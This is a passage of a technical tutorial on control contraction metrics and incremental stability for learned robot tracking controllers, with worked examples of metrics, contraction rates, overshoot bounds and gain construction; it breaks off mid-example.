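# Stability guarantees for learned robot controllers: control contraction metrics and the effect of unknown dynamics

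## Background: tracking controllers, models and incremental stability

A control contraction metric is used to design feedback controllers, the programs that steer a robot by comparing what it is doing with what it should be doing. The metric is a rule for measuring the distance between two states of the robot, and it may vary from state to state. If an engineer can find a suitable metric, some controller will make the robot converge exponentially fast to any path that its equations of motion permit. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as the metric and the controller together. The proofs of stability depend on a model of how the robot moves. Every such model has some error, whether an engineer derived it from physics or fitted it to data, so the practical question is how much of the guarantee still holds despite that error.

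### Models, controllers and references

The state x of a robot is a list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, determines how it will move. Four numbers are enough for a simple wheeled robot: its position (p, q) on the floor, its heading θ and its speed v. The control input u lists the quantities that the controller sets directly, here the turning rate ω and the acceleration a. A differential equation then gives the rate at which each part of the state changes:

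dp/dt = v cos θ, dq/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a

These equations are an instance of a control-affine system, which has the general form

dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u

The drift f(x) is the state's rate of change when the input is zero. Here, that means the robot rolls straight ahead at constant speed. The actuation matrix B(x) determines how the inputs affect each part of the state. "Affine" means that doubling the input doubles its effect. A drone fits the same form, with thrust and torques as inputs and about twelve numbers in the state. *Control Contraction Metrics* (Manchester and Slotine, 2015) also starts from this form. The wheeled-robot equations leave out tyre slip, motor lag and many other effects. The symbol d denotes the resulting model error, which is the difference between the state's true rate of change and the rate the model predicts.

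A feedback controller is a function that takes the current state and returns an input. Substituting it into the model leaves no free input, so the starting state determines everything that follows. The robot and its controller together form the closed loop.

A tracking controller also takes in a reference trajectory, which consists of a path x\*(t) and a control u\*(t) that together satisfy the model at every moment. This condition rules out many paths. For example, no choice of ω and a makes the wheeled robot slide straight sideways. When the robot is exactly on the reference, the controller applies u\* with no correction, so the reference is itself a trajectory of the closed loop.

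### Learned controllers and their test runs

An engineer designing a conventional controller chooses a formula and tunes a few gains. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, which an optimisation algorithm sets. The algorithm may fit the weights to recordings of a skilled operator or adjust them by trial and error in a simulator. It may also minimise a loss, which measures how badly the network violates a condition the designer wants to hold, such as a stability inequality. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods of this last kind. Its premise is that learned controllers perform impressively on hard problems but offer little transparency and no guarantee of safety or stability.

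Good test runs do not provide the missing guarantee, because they visit finitely many states and the robot can occupy a continuum of them. A coarse grid with 100 values per state variable has 100 million points for the wheeled robot and 10²⁴ for the drone (our own arithmetic). A success rate does not limit what the network does between the tested points, let alone outside the range they cover.

Performance can drop sharply outside that range. In *SEAR* (2026), one robot policy succeeded on 94.4% of test states from the benchmark it had practised on, 66.0% when the simulated hardware had faults, and 47.7% when the scene changed. That policy was program code with no neural network in its control law, so the problem is not limited to neural controllers. However, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) describes neural controllers as particularly vulnerable to such shifts and hard to analyse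 formally. In *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), camera-guided policies learned from demonstrations reached their goals reliably in clean conditions but often drifted out of the safe set and failed in unfamiliar ones.

A drone experiment in *Neural-ESO* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. The researchers trained a network to learn the aerodynamic disturbance near the ground in a normal landing environment, then placed a slope beside the landing zone. A standard feedback law with the network added now oscillated badly. The same feedback law did best when paired with a disturbance estimator that had no learned part.

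### Lyapunov functions, positive definite matrices and the Jacobian

A Lyapunov function is the oldest tool for proving something about all starting states at once. An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stays at rest. A Lyapunov function V(x) is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never increases along any trajectory. Dawson and colleagues call it a pseudo-energy, like the energy of a pendulum that friction slows until it hangs still. A trajectory that starts where V = 5 therefore stays in the region where V ≤ 5. If V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the trajectory must converge to the equilibrium.

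A stronger inequality also bounds how fast the system converges. If dV/dt ≤ −2λV at every state, then V(t) ≤ V(0) exp(−2λt), and when V is the squared distance to the equilibrium, the distance shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least λ. The method is attractive for complicated robots because the inequality can be checked state by state without solving the differential equation.

Squared distance need not mean ordinary squared distance. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v, and the square root of vᵀMv then behaves as a length. With the identity matrix it is ordinary length. With the diagonal matrix that has entries 1 and 9, a unit step along the second axis counts as 3. For constants m_low and m_high that bound the eigenvalues of M from below and above,

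m_low |v|² ≤ vᵀMv ≤ m_high |v|²

so one can always translate between the two notions of length at a known cost. When M depends on the state, the ruler changes from place to place, and the length of a path is the sum of many small steps, each under the local ruler.

The Jacobian ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the rate of the i-th state changes per unit change in the j-th state. When B is constant, as it is for the wheeled robot, a small gap δ between two trajectories with the same inputs obeys dδ/dt = (∂f/∂x)δ to first order. Suppose the robot drives along the p axis at 2 m/s. The entry that links sideways velocity to heading is v cos θ = 2, so a heading error of 0.1 radians produces a sideways drift of 0.2 m/s (our own arithmetic). Because the Jacobian varies with the state, the same gap may shrink in one region and grow in another.

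### One resting point or every trajectory

A Lyapunov function for an equilibrium controls the distance from each trajectory to one point. Incremental exponential stability is a bound on the distance between any two trajectories a and b of the closed loop:

|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ κ exp(−λt) |x_a(0) − x_b(0)|

Here λ is the contraction rate and κ ≥ 1 is the overshoot factor. With κ = 3 and λ = 0.5 per second, an initial gap of 0.2 might grow at first, but never beyond 0.6. The bound falls to 0.2 after 2.2 seconds and to 0.02 after 6.8 seconds (our arithmetic). Because the reference is a trajectory of the closed loop, the same inequality bounds the tracking error.

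For linear systems, stability of an equilibrium and incremental stability are equivalent, as Simpson-Porco and Bullo note in *Contraction Theory on Riemannian Manifolds*. The difference between two solutions of dx/dt = Ax is also a solution, so if every solution decays to zero, the difference between any two does too. This argument does not hold for nonlinear systems, where Simpson-Porco and Bullo describe incremental stability as a much stronger property. *Backstepping Controller Synthesis and Characterizations of Incremental Stability* (Zamani, van de Wouw and Majumdar, 2012) likewise treats it as a requirement on every trajectory.

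*Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) shows how much convergence and incremental stability can differ. Its example is a planar system with one moving solution that attracts all the others. A trajectory at distance r from that solution spirals inward, with r decaying like exp(−t), and circles it at angular speed r². Two trajectories that start in the same direction from the solution, at distances 100 and 100.05, are on opposite sides of it half a time unit later, about 121 apart (our own arithmetic). A simple quadratic Lyapunov function proves that both still converge to it.

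Rüffer and colleagues also prove that uniform convergence to one solution implies incremental stability on a compact set that trajectories never leave, though it does not in general. This is somewhat reassuring for real robots, which operate in bounded regions. But the theorem establishes only that some decaying bound exists. It does not give values for λ and κ, and an engineer needs both to keep a drone clear of a wall.

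Incremental stability also does not guarantee that a system has a stable resting point. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the example dx/dt = −x + exp(t). Any two solutions approach each other at rate 1, but both go to infinity, so there is no resting point. For a robot, incremental stability keeps it near its reference, so keeping it safe also requires a safe reference.

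Tsukamoto and colleagues use a second system to show why a Lyapunov function does not simply convert into a tracking proof:

dx1/dt = −x1 + x1x2, dx2/dt = −x1² − x2

The function V = (x1² + x2²)/2 satisfies dV/dt = −2V, so every trajectory converges to the origin exponentially at rate 1. But at the state (0, 3), the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 2 and −1, so a small gap in x1 grows at rate 2 (our own arithmetic). Ordinary distance therefore fails as a measure of convergence between trajectories. A state-dependent distance might still work, and the contraction inequality tests whether a given one does.

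### A system with a good controller and an unreachable target

In those examples the feedback is already in place. Manchester and Slotine give a case in which the choice of controller is open and still no choice is good enough. The system is

dx1/dt = −2x1 + x1² − x2² + u
dx2/dt = −6x2 + 2x1x2

With u = 0 it has four equilibria: (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, √3) and (3, −√3). The feedback law u = −x1² − x2² changes the first equation to dx1/dt = −2x1 − 2x2². Now take V = x1² + x2². Its rate of change contains the terms −4x1x2² and +4x1x2², which cancel and leave

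dV/dt = −4x1² − 12x2² ≤ −4V

The distance to the origin therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2t) from any starting point in the plane, which is a strong guarantee for the task of returning to the origin.

Suppose the task changes to holding the state at (3, √3). This is a valid reference trajectory, because resting there with u\* = 0 satisfies the model. The second equation factors as dx2/dt = x2(2x1 − 6), so if x2 is zero, it stays zero whatever x1 and u are. A system that starts at the origin, where the first controller brings it, therefore stays at least √3 ≈ 1.73 from the target forever. The factorization also means x2 can never change sign, so a system that starts with x2 < 0 cannot reach the target either (our own arithmetic).

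The obstruction lies in the dynamics, so more training data or a larger network would not help. Manchester and Slotine call a system universally exponentially stabilisable if, for every reference trajectory, one can construct a controller that achieves an exponential bound from every initial state, with the same λ and κ for all trajectories and initial states. This system does not meet this definition, even though a controller stabilises its origin globally.

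Many robots need something close to the stronger property because engineers separate planning from control. A planner computes reference trajectories, often several times a second, and a faster controller follows them. When a pedestrian steps in front of a delivery robot, the planner issues a new path that was not known at design time. In *Control Contraction Metrics and Universal Stabilizability*, Manchester and Slotine (2013) observe that constructing a control Lyapunov function, which some choice of input can always decrease, requires knowing in advance which solution it should stabilise. Dawson and colleagues note that a controller designed for fixed points can follow a target that moves slowly enough, but the new path may require a fast swerve. If a bound holds for every reference trajectory, the designer needs no new proof for this path, and the robot's distance from it at the moment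 of the switch becomes the initial gap.

### Origins

Contraction analysis is usually traced to a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, who studied whether trajectories converge by analysing the small gaps between them. In *Some ancestors of contraction analysis* (2005), however, Jouffroy found most of the results in a 1949 paper by the mathematician D. C. Lewis, which several later authors seem not to have known. Lohmiller and Slotine connected the subject to the theory of linear time-varying systems, and control engineers adopted their version. Ian Manchester and Slotine then extended it from analysis to controller design. They introduced control contraction metrics in a 2013 conference paper and developed the general theory in a 2015 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2017. Contraction theory is now used well beyond robotics. The tutorial *Advances in Contraction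 Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, covers topics from online optimisation to neural networks whose parameterisation guarantees that they are contracting.

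## Testing whether a closed loop contracts

Take the controller as given, with control law u = k(x, t). The closed loop is then

dx/dt = F(x, t), with F(x, t) = f(x) + B(x)k(x, t)

F depends on time because the controller also uses the reference x\*(t) and u\*(t). We need to determine whether every small gap between trajectories shrinks at rate λ when measured with a proposed metric M(x), and what that implies for larger gaps.

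### From a small gap to a matrix inequality

Let δx be a small gap between two trajectories. To first order it obeys dδx/dt = J δx, where J = ∂F/∂x is the Jacobian of the closed loop, including the derivatives of the controller. For ordinary squared length, the product rule gives

d/dt(δxᵀδx) = δxᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δx

*Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics and SOS* (Aylward, Parrilo and Slotine, 2008) starts from the case where the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is at most −λ at every state, where J is the Jacobian of the closed-loop dynamics. Every small gap between trajectories then shrinks at rate λ or faster.

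With a metric in the middle, there are three factors that change with time, so the product rule gives three terms:

d/dt(δxᵀMδx) = δxᵀ(Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ)δx

Here Ṁ is the rate at which M changes as the robot moves. Each of its entries is the gradient of the corresponding entry of M, multiplied by F. The contraction inequality is

Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ ≤ −2λM

where "≤" means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalue. Wherever it holds, the squared length δxᵀMδx decays at a rate of at least 2λ, and the length itself at a rate of at least λ.

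Papers differ in what they put on the right-hand side of the inequality. Aylward and colleagues use −βM, as do Giesl, Hafstein and Kawan in *Review on Contraction Analysis and Computation of Contraction Metrics*. Their β is twice the λ used here, so reading β as the rate overstates how fast the robot converges by a factor of two. Other papers use −εI, which implies a rate of at least ε/(2m_high) if M has an upper bound m_high. Without an upper bound on M, this version does not guarantee exponential convergence.

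Many neural controllers have no Jacobian at some states. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise, has a kink wherever a unit switches on. For a constant M, one can compare pairs of states x and y directly:

(x − y)ᵀM(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ −λ(x − y)ᵀM(x − y)

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) proves that one such condition, called one-sided Lipschitz, is equivalent to contraction for continuous dynamics. The condition does not require derivatives.

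### From small gaps to ordinary distance

The geodesic between two states is the shortest path between them under M. Call its length d(x_a, x_b). Giesl and colleagues pass from small gaps to finite ones by drawing the geodesic between the two starting states and letting every point on it move with the closed loop. Each short piece of the curve is a small gap, so the total length L(t) also shrinks at rate λ. The moved curve is in general no longer a geodesic, as Manchester and Slotine point out. But it still joins the two trajectories, so the shortest path between them cannot be longer than it is:

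d(x_a(t), x_b(t)) ≤ L(t) ≤ exp(−λt) d(x_a(0), x_b(0))

There is no overshoot in this bound. It enters when one converts back to ordinary distance. The straight segment between two states has length at most √m_high |x_a − x_b| under the metric, and the geodesic is no longer than that. In the other direction, every path between the states is at least as long as the straight segment in ordinary terms, so d is at least √m_low |x_a − x_b|. Using the first bound at time 0 and the second at time t gives

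|x_a(t) − x_b(t)| ≤ κ exp(−λt) |x_a(0) − x_b(0)|, with κ = √(m_high/m_low)

Multiplying M by a constant changes neither λ nor κ. What matters is how much the ruler varies between directions and between places.

Without the lower bound m_low, the inequality does not guarantee that trajectories converge. In our own example, dx/dt = 1 with the metric M(x) = exp(−2x), the Jacobian is zero and Ṁ = −2M, so the inequality holds with λ = 1. Yet any two trajectories stay the same distance apart, and their distance under the metric shrinks only because M decreases as x grows. Zamani and colleagues also need the lower bound to rule out paths of finite length that run off to infinity, which ensures that a geodesic exists between every pair of states.

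### Rate against overshoot in a linear example

The simplest closed loop that shows the difficulty is

dx1/dt = −x1 + 4x2, dx2/dt = −x2

Both eigenvalues of J are −1, so every trajectory converges to the origin. With M = I, however, the test fails because J + Jᵀ has eigenvalues 2 and −6. A gap between trajectories along the direction (1, 1) initially grows at rate 1, because x2 affects the rate of change of x1 with a coupling coefficient of 4. Giesl and colleagues show that the test fails in this way whenever this coefficient is 2 or more.

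Setting M = diag(1, k²) counts gaps in x2 as k times longer. In the rescaled coordinates (x1, kx2), the coupling falls from 4 to 4/k, and the symmetric part of the Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 + 2/k and −1 − 2/k, so the rate is λ = 1 − 2/k, which is positive when k > 2. The eigenvalues of M are 1 and k², so κ = k. The table gives the bound on a gap that starts at size 1, next to the largest gap that can actually occur (our own arithmetic).

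| Metric | λ | κ | Bound at t = 1 | Bound at t = 5 | Bound at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 2.15 | 0.57 | 0.107 |
| k = 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.43 | 0.33 | 0.027 |
| k = 8 | 0.75 | 8 | 3.78 | 0.19 | 0.0044 |
| k = 16 | 0.875 | 16 | 6.67 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| True worst case | | | 1.56 | 0.14 | 0.0018 |

A faster contraction rate λ comes with a larger overshoot factor κ, so no row of the table gives the tightest bound at all times. The metric with k = 4 gives the tighter bound until t ≈ 2.8, and the one with k = 8 is tighter after that. A small κ is preferable when the first second after replanning a path matters most, and a large λ is preferable when accuracy after a long run matters most. Papers should report both constants because the bound depends on both.

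The system itself causes part of this trade-off. A gap in x2 produces a gap in x1 that evolves as 4t exp(−t), which eventually exceeds any constant times exp(−t), so no finite κ allows λ = 1. Another part arises because the bound is loose. The true gap never exceeds 1.57 times its starting value, while the metric with k = 8 allows a factor of 8.

A closed loop that fails the test with one metric may still contract in another. Any linear system whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts passes with some constant metric, which can be found by solving the Lyapunov equation JᵀM + MJ = −C for any positive definite C. The obvious choice, C = I, gives M = (0.5, 1; 1, 4.5) here. This metric passes, but its λ of 0.11 and κ of 4.2 are both worse than those of diag(1, 16) (our own arithmetic).

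### When the metric must vary with the state

For nonlinear systems, a constant M is often not enough. The background section introduced a system from Tsukamoto and colleagues in which every trajectory converges to the origin but small gaps can grow:

dx1/dt = −x1 + x1x2, dx2/dt = −x1² − x2

At the state (0, 1.5), the Jacobian is diagonal with entries 0.5 and −1. Because one eigenvalue is positive, no constant metric can pass there. Now try

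M(x) = exp(x2) diag(1, 1/2)

The off-diagonal terms of JᵀM + MJ cancel, and the diagonal terms give contraction rates of 1 + (x1² − x2)/2 for gaps in x1 and 1 + (x1² + x2)/2 for gaps in x2. On the disc of radius 1.5 around the origin, both rates are at least 0.25, and κ is about 6.3 (our own arithmetic).

The term Ṁ explains the difference. At (0, 1.5) the state is moving towards smaller x2, where the metric assigns a shorter length to the same gap, and this outweighs the growth in the gap itself. κ accounts for that growth. Checking a learned metric using only the Jacobian, or dropping Ṁ to save computation, can therefore give the wrong result.

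Because Ṁ contains F, it depends on every signal that enters the closed loop. Adding a constant 0.5 to dx2/dt leaves the Jacobian unchanged, but the state at (0, 1.5) moves down more slowly, and the contraction rate there falls from 0.25 to zero. *Global exponential stability (and contraction of an unforced system) does not imply entrainment to periodic inputs* (2023) shows more generally that a system that contracts with no input may not settle into a periodic motion when the input is periodic. For a tracking controller, the inequality therefore has to hold for every reference the planner might issue, not only for one fixed at a resting state.

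### Whether a metric always exists

Conversely, Andrieu, Jayawardhana and Praly (2016) prove in *Transverse exponential stability and applications* that a closed loop with exponentially converging trajectories has a contraction metric under certain conditions. Their result covers systems of the form dx/dt = F(x), where F does not depend explicitly on time, solutions exist for all future time, and the first three derivatives of F are bounded. If such a system is incrementally exponentially stable, with the same λ and κ for all pairs of states, then it has a metric with finite bounds m_low and m_high that satisfies a contraction inequality.

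Their construction is explicit. Let Φ(x, s) be the matrix that turns a small gap at x into the gap s seconds later, and set

M(x) = ∫ Φ(x, s)ᵀΦ(x, s) ds, from s = 0 to infinity

Then δxᵀMδx is the integral of the squared gap over all future time. The integral is finite because the gap decays exponentially, and it falls as time passes because the earliest part drops out. For the linear example, this M is the Lyapunov solution above, whose rate is only 0.11. The theorem guarantees that a metric exists, but the convergence rate obtained from this metric may be much slower than the system's actual rate. The metric is also hard to compute, since finding Φ requires solving the differential equation.

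In the system from Tsukamoto and colleagues, every trajectory converges to the origin at rate 1, but a small gap in x1 that starts at the state (0, c) grows by a factor of exp(c − 1)/c before it decays. This factor is 2.5 for c = 3 and 810 for c = 10 (our own arithmetic). It has no upper limit as c increases, so no single κ bounds it over the whole plane, and no metric with finite bounds can satisfy the conditions there.

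Giesl and colleagues report that, for systems without explicit time dependence, an exponentially stable equilibrium has a contraction metric on compact subsets of its basin of attraction, the set of states from which trajectories converge to it. They also explain a weakness in the better-known converse from Lohmiller and Slotine's 1998 paper. That version builds a metric along each trajectory by solving a differential equation forward in time. The resulting metric may grow without bound, in which case m_high does not exist and κ is undefined.

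For someone building a controller, the converse matters mainly when a search for a metric fails. A metric may still exist outside the family of polynomials or networks that the search covered.

### Contraction regions and forward invariance

The inequality usually holds only on part of the state space, and the contraction region is the set of states where it has been proven to hold. The inequality does not guarantee that trajectories stay in this region. In the example above, the metric exp(x2) diag(1, 1/2) gives a rate of at least 0.25 on the whole strip where x2 is between −1.5 and 1.5. At the state (4, 0), in the middle of the strip, dx2/dt is −16. By our calculation, a trajectory starting there leaves the strip after about 0.12 time units, and the proof no longer applies to it after that.

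A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The disc of radius 1.5 is forward invariant because the distance to the origin always shrinks. An engineer can often prove forward invariance by showing that F points inwards everywhere on the boundary of the set, or by choosing a set of the form V(x) ≤ c for a Lyapunov function V. This proof is separate from the contraction inequality, which bounds the rate but does not establish forward invariance. Regional theorems therefore assume forward invariance. For example, *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria* (2019) assumes that a set is compact, connected and forward invariant when proving that it contains exactly one equilibrium.

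The geodesic between two trajectories can leave a region even when both trajectories stay inside it. Under the metric exp(x2) diag(1, 1/2), the same displacement is shorter at smaller x2, so geodesics bend towards smaller x2. The states (−0.5, −1.41) and (0.5, −1.41) are both in the disc of radius 1.5, but by our own calculation the geodesic between them reaches x2 ≈ −1.54, which is outside the disc. This matters because the proof moves every point of the geodesic with the closed loop and needs the contraction inequality to hold at all of them.

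Simpson-Porco and Bullo handle this by allowing a longer path. Suppose any two states in the region can be joined by a path that stays inside it and is at most K times as long as the geodesic distance. If the region is also forward invariant and solutions exist for all time, the distance under the metric is at most K exp(−λt) times its starting value. In a convex region, the straight segment between the two states can serve as the path. We derived the ordinary-distance bound, with the same κ as before, by starting the proof from that segment and using bounds on M that hold over the region.

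For tracking, a theorem from Lohmiller and Slotine, restated by Aylward and colleagues, removes the need for a separate invariance proof. If a ball of constant radius around the reference, measured by the metric, stays inside the contraction region at all times, then every trajectory that starts in the ball stays in it and converges to the reference. In ordinary units, if the robot starts within r of the reference, the reference only needs to stay inside the region and more than κr from its edge. With κ = 4 and r = 0.2 m, the margin is 0.8 m (our own arithmetic). A planner can check this for each new path if it has the region and κ.

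On some regions, no controller can make the closed loop contract. Simpson-Porco and Bullo show that a system without explicit time dependence cannot contract everywhere on a compact space with no boundary. The headings of a wheeled robot form such a space (a circle), as do the orientations of a drone. A claim of "global" contraction for such a robot is worth checking, because it probably relies on treating the angle as a number on an infinite line.

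### Obstacles and actuator limits

The contraction inequality does not account for obstacles. If the reference passes 0.5 m from a shelf and the robot starts 0.2 m off course, a bound with κ = 4 allows it to stray by 0.8 m, so it can hit the shelf without violating the guarantee. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) traces the difficulty of combining safety with incremental stability to the form of the two properties. Staying in a safe set is a condition on each trajectory alone, whereas incremental stability is a condition on pairs of trajectories. A safety filter that corrects the control near a boundary may correct two nearby trajectories differently. If the analysis only bounds that difference by a constant, it cannot show that the distance between the trajectories shrinks to zero.

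Their own design builds the safe set into the measure of distance. They choose a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, pick an interior point x_c, and use the coordinates (x − x_c)/h(x). These grow to infinity at the boundary, so a trajectory that stays bounded in these coordinates stays inside the safe set. They also prove incremental stability in the same coordinates. The method relies on the strong assumption that the inputs can push the state in every direction independently. The wheeled robot has two inputs for four state variables, so the method does not apply to it.

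Actuator limits are simpler to handle but also easy to miss. In our own example, the system dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −2x has the closed loop dx/dt = −x, which contracts everywhere at rate 1. Suppose the motor can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1. The control then saturates once |x| exceeds 0.5, and for larger positive x the true closed loop is dx/dt = x − 1. A robot that starts at 0.8 still returns to zero, but one that starts at 1.1 diverges. The original test passed at both states because it used the derivative of a control law that the motor could not carry out. If the limit is written into k before the test, J equals +1 wherever |x| > 0.5, and the test with M = 1 correctly fails there.

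## Finding a control contraction metric and computing the control from it

The test in the previous section needs a controller, because the Jacobian of the closed loop contains the derivatives of the control law. Searching for a metric and a controller together is awkward, because the contraction inequality multiplies one unknown by the other. Manchester and Slotine remove the controller from the condition, requiring only that some controller could make every small gap shrink. They then build the controller from the metric. An engineer can therefore compute the metric before knowing which paths the planner will issue. Singh, Landry and colleagues (2019) split the work this way for robots in *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory*, computing the structure of the controller offline and tracking any feasible trajectory online.

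### Gaps that the input cannot influence

Let δx be a small gap between two states, and δu the small difference between the inputs applied at them. To first order,

dδx/dt = A δx + B δu

where A is ∂f/∂x plus, for each input u_i, the term u_i ∂b_i/∂x. Here b_i is the i-th column of B, so the extra terms vanish when B is constant. The squared length of the gap changes at the rate

d/dt(δxᵀMδx) = δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA)δx + 2δxᵀMBδu

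The controller determines δu. If δxᵀMB is not zero, a large enough δu of the right sign makes the last term as negative as necessary. If δxᵀMB is zero, δu has no effect and the gap has to shrink unaided. This gives the CCM condition, which must hold for all x and all u:

whenever δx ≠ 0 and δxᵀMB = 0, δxᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δx < 0

Gaps with δxᵀMB = 0 are orthogonal, under the metric, to the directions in which the inputs push. Which gaps these are depends on M, and that gives the search its freedom. Take our own example

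dx1/dt = x1 + x2, dx2/dt = u

With M = I, the orthogonal gaps are those in x1 alone. They grow at rate 1, so the condition fails. With M = (5, 2; 2, 1), the orthogonal gaps are multiples of (1, −2), for which dδx1/dt = δx1 + δx2 = −δx1. They shrink at rate 1, so the condition holds for every λ below 1. Under this metric, a state counts as close to the reference when x2 is already pulling x1 back. The drawback is an overshoot factor κ of about 5.8.

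### Removing the input from the condition

Both Ṁ and A contain u, and the condition has to hold for every u. The expression is affine in u, so if u had a nonzero coefficient, a large input of the wrong sign would violate the inequality. In their first paper, Manchester and Slotine avoided this by requiring W to be constant along the directions in which the inputs act. Their later version allows B to vary and uses two conditions. Below, ∂_f M denotes the rate at which M changes as the state moves along f, and ∂_b M denotes the same rate along a column b of B.

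- **C1:** whenever δx ≠ 0 and δxᵀMB = 0, δxᵀ(∂_f M + (∂f/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂f/∂x) + 2λM)δx < 0.
- **C2:** for every column b of B, ∂_b M + (∂b/∂x)ᵀM + M(∂b/∂x) = 0.

C1 is the CCM condition with the input set to zero. C2 means that lengths under the metric do not change when all states flow along b, which makes b a Killing field of the metric. If B is a block of zeros above an identity matrix, as for the wheeled robot, C2 means that M cannot depend on the directly actuated states, which for that robot are heading and speed.

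C2 is stricter than the CCM condition. Tsukamoto and colleagues give a weaker version that requires the equality only for gaps orthogonal to the actuated directions. The full version simplifies the controller, because the gain then depends on x but not on u.

### The dual metric, the multiplier and the gain

C1 is a poor starting point for a search, because M appears in the inequality and also determines which gaps the inequality applies to. The substitution η = Mδx, with the dual metric W = M⁻¹, removes this problem. C1 becomes

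whenever η ≠ 0 and ηᵀB = 0, ηᵀ(−∂_f W + (∂f/∂x)W + W(∂f/∂x)ᵀ + 2λW)η < 0

The relevant vectors η are now known in advance, and W enters both the inequality and C2 linearly. If two dual metrics satisfy these conditions, so does their average, which makes the search convex. The rate λ has to be fixed first because it multiplies W, and Tsukamoto and colleagues describe a line search for choosing it. The eigenvalues of W lie between 1/m_high and 1/m_low, so κ can be computed from either matrix. The inequality still has to hold at infinitely many states, and the next section explains how to solve it numerically.

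A result from matrix algebra, Finsler's theorem, removes the word "whenever". C1 holds exactly when there is a scalar function ρ(x), called a multiplier, such that at every state

−∂_f W + (∂f/∂x)W + W(∂f/∂x)ᵀ − ρBBᵀ + 2λW < 0

The term ρBBᵀ contributes nothing in the directions with ηᵀB = 0 and helps in all others. The inequality is jointly convex in W and ρ, and a solution gives the gain directly:

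K(x) = −½ρ(x)B(x)ᵀW(x)⁻¹

Setting δu = Kδx turns 2δxᵀMBδu into −ρ|BᵀMδx|², which is the contraction the inequality requires. Any larger ρ also works, so in theory a designer can raise the gain without limit. On a real robot, the gain is limited by motor lag and saturation, which the model omits.

In the linear example, W = (1, −2; −2, 5). With λ = 0.5, the inequality holds for any constant ρ above 6, and ρ = 8 gives K = (−8, −4). The resulting controller for a target at the origin is u = −8x1 − 4x2 (our own arithmetic). *Distributed Nonlinear Control Design using Separable Control Contraction Metrics* (2018) states that, in general, the method reduces to linear feedback when the metric and gain are both constant.

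### What the metric guarantees

Theorem 1 of Manchester and Slotine starts from a metric with bounds m_low and m_high that satisfies the CCM condition for all x and u. For every reference trajectory and every starting state, one can then construct a control for which

|x(t) − x\*(t)| ≤ κ exp(−λt) |x(0) − x\*(0)|, with κ = √(m_high/m_low)

The theorem covers three kinds of control. The first is computed once at the start and runs without feedback. The second uses measurements taken at sample times with any spacing. The third is continuous feedback, defined at almost every state and at every state near the reference.

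The preprint uses α1 and α2 for m_low and m_high. Its theorem statement inverts the overshoot, giving √(α1/α2) where the proof derives √(α2/α1). The printed ratio is at most 1, and any value below 1 would make the bound false at t = 0. Tsukamoto and colleagues restate the theorem with the correct ratio, as does *Guaranteed Nonlinear Tracking in the Presence of DNN-Learned Dynamics With Contraction Metrics* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2021).

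The tracking bound concerns the distance to the reference. Manchester and Slotine (2014) point out in *Control Contraction Metrics, Robust Control, and Observer Duality* that their controller need not make the closed loop contract in every direction, only along the geodesic to the reference. Two robots that follow the same reference both converge to it, but the distance between them may grow for a while. Such a closed loop can fail the test in the previous section and still satisfy the tracking bound.

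### From a gain to a control

The gain K gives the difference in input between two neighbouring states, while the robot may be far from its reference. The 2014 paper pictures a chain of states from x\* to x. If every link gets shorter, the far end moves towards x\*. With infinitely many links the chain becomes a curve, and the controller works as follows:

1. Measure x and find the geodesic γ(s) that starts at γ(0) = x\* and ends at γ(1) = x.
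2. Integrate the gain along it: u = u\* + ∫ K(γ(s)) (dγ/ds) ds, from s = 0 to 1.
3. Apply u, and repeat at the next sample.

Between samples, the scheme in the theorem uses the model to move every point of the curve forward, each under its own control, and keeps updating u from the moved curve. The curve shrinks at rate λ, and the geodesic found at the next sample cannot be longer than the curve, so any spacing between samples works when the model is exact. Many digital controllers instead hold u constant between samples. The theorem does not cover that scheme, which relies on sampling fast enough.

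The integral can depend on the path. For example, with the gain K = (x2, 0), integrating from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives 0.5 along the straight line, 0 along x1 first and then x2, and 1 in the opposite order (our own arithmetic). If K were the Jacobian of an ordinary feedback law k(x), every path would give the same result, which requires ∂K_ij/∂x_k = ∂K_ik/∂x_j. Manchester and Slotine note that this constraint is not jointly convex in W and ρ, so imposing it would make the search for them nonconvex. Integrating along the geodesic specifies the path, so the constraint is not needed.

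Computing the control requires only the weaker property of path integrability, meaning that the integral along a given smooth curve has a unique solution. This always holds when K depends on x alone. If K also depends on u, the control appears on both sides of the equation and has to be solved for along the curve. A solution still exists if K is at most affine in u, but may not if K grows faster. For example, the solution of dv/ds = v² with v = 1 at s = 0 reaches infinity at s = 1.

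### A two-state example from start to finish

Manchester and Slotine give a small system on which every step can be done by hand:

dx1/dt = −x1 − x1³ + x2², dx2/dt = u

The input acts directly on x2 and affects x1 only through x2², so it can push x1 up but never down. Therefore, no reference can rest at a negative x1.

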